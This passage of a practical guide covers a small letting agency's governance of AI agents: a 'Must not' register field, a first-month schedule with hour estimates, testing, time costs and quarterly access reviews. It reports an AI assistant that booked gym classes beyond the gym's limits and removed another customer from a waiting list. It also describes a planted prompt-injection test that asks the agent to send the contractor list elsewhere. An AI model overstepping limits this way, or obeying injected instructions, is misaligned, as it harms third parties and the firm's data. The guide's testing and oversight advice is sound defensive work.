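People are most likely to leave the "Must not" field blank, because the purpose seems to make it obvious. Dynamic Business describes a case from August in which an AI assistant got its user the gym classes they wanted by booking further ahead than the gym allowed and removing another customer from a waiting list. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules for this reason. The property manager should copy the "Must not" line into the agent's instructions, though most of the protection has to come from the agent's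 permissions.

The register also needs short entries for agents that the firm turned down. If the office manager refuses a browser assistant, a one-line entry will save the next person from asking and show which jobs staff still want help with.

### The first month

The schedule has twelve jobs over four weeks, starting on 4 January 2027. The hours are estimates for an office with ordinary business subscriptions and no serious unexpected problems.

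| Week | Job | Owner | Office manager | Property manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask everyone which AI tools they use, and go through their connected apps and browser extensions with them | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Turn on multi-factor authentication, with passkeys and a separate login for administrators | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Limit which apps staff can connect, and revoke the ones nobody needs | – | 1 | – |
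| 2 | Open the business AI account, accept the data agreement and write to the insurer | 1.5 | 1 | – |
| 2 | Create the agent account and its mailbox | – | 2 | – |
| 2 | Prepare the agent's three files and set its permissions | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Write the stop procedure and rehearse it | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| 3 | Set up an independent backup and restore one folder from it | – | 1.5 | – |
| 3 | Explain the staff rule at a meeting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
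| 3 | Try the agent on 20 made-up repair requests | – | – | 1 |
| 4 | Run the agent on real requests, approving every email | – | – | 1 |
| 4 | Check the week's messages and decide whether to continue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | **Total hours** | **3.75** | **13.5** | **4.5** |

The other seven people each spend about an hour on the conversation, the new login and the meeting, which brings the total to about 29 hours.

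The three jobs in week 1 are a quarter of the list. If the agency stops there, like the toolkit's users, it will at least know which agents it has, and staff will find it harder to connect more without asking. An agency that doesn't want any agents should still do the week 1 jobs, hold the staff meeting and set up the backup.

The made-up requests in week 3 should include a few awkward ones: a tenant who doesn't give an address, a repair that costs more than the landlord's limit, and a smell of gas. One request should contain an instruction to send the contractor list to another email address, which can be the office manager's own. If the agent drafts that email, the agency should choose a different product. Even if the agent resists this attack, others may still work.

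By the end of week 4 the property manager will have read about 40 drafts. The agency should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. A reasonable test is that at least 30 drafts needed no more than a word or two changed, and that none would have sent a contractor to the wrong home. If the agent fails this test, the property manager can try narrower instructions for another week, or the agency can close the account and put a form on its website.

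The agent also has to save more time than it takes to govern. On the estimates used for the letting agency so far, upkeep of the agent's files takes about 42 hours a year, approvals about 35, the Friday checks about 8 and the quarterly reviews about 12. That makes 97 hours, or 23 minutes per working day. Set-up brings the first year's total to 126 hours, or half an hour per working day. If the repairs agent saves the property manager less than that, the agency loses time in the first year even if nothing goes wrong. About half of the set-up time goes on things the firm should have anyway, so the first-year total slightly overstates the time the agent adds. The total also leaves out subscription costs, which increase the saving needed.

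### Every three months

In its template, the National AI Centre suggests reviewing the policy once a year, with extra reviews after a serious incident, an important new technology or a change in the law. A year is too long for agents, whose makers can add features or change the approval settings within weeks. The letting agency's first review is due by 30 April, and it goes like this:

1. The office manager asks each person which AI tools they used this month, whose accounts they used and what they connected (30 minutes).
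2. The office manager compares the answers and the lists of connected apps with the register, starting with the shared mailboxes (30 minutes).
3. The office manager restores a folder from the backup and opens several files (20 minutes).
4. The owner and the office manager stop the agent, time how long it takes and start it again (15 minutes).
5. The owner, the office manager and the property manager go through each row of the register and decide whether that agent keeps its access, loses some of it or ends (25 minutes).

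That is about three hours of work between them. In April, the office manager should also look for the new official guidance on agents from the UK and Australia, since either could replace parts of the agency's two pages.

For each row, the office manager checks whether the agent used all of its access. If the repairs agent never opened the contractor list because the property manager always picks the plumber, the office manager removes the agent's access to the list. Non-urgent requests for more access wait until this meeting.

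If the review doesn't happen, the agent's access ends on the date in the register and the office manager suspends the account. The date should also be in the owner's calendar, because an office that is too busy to do the review may also miss the date.
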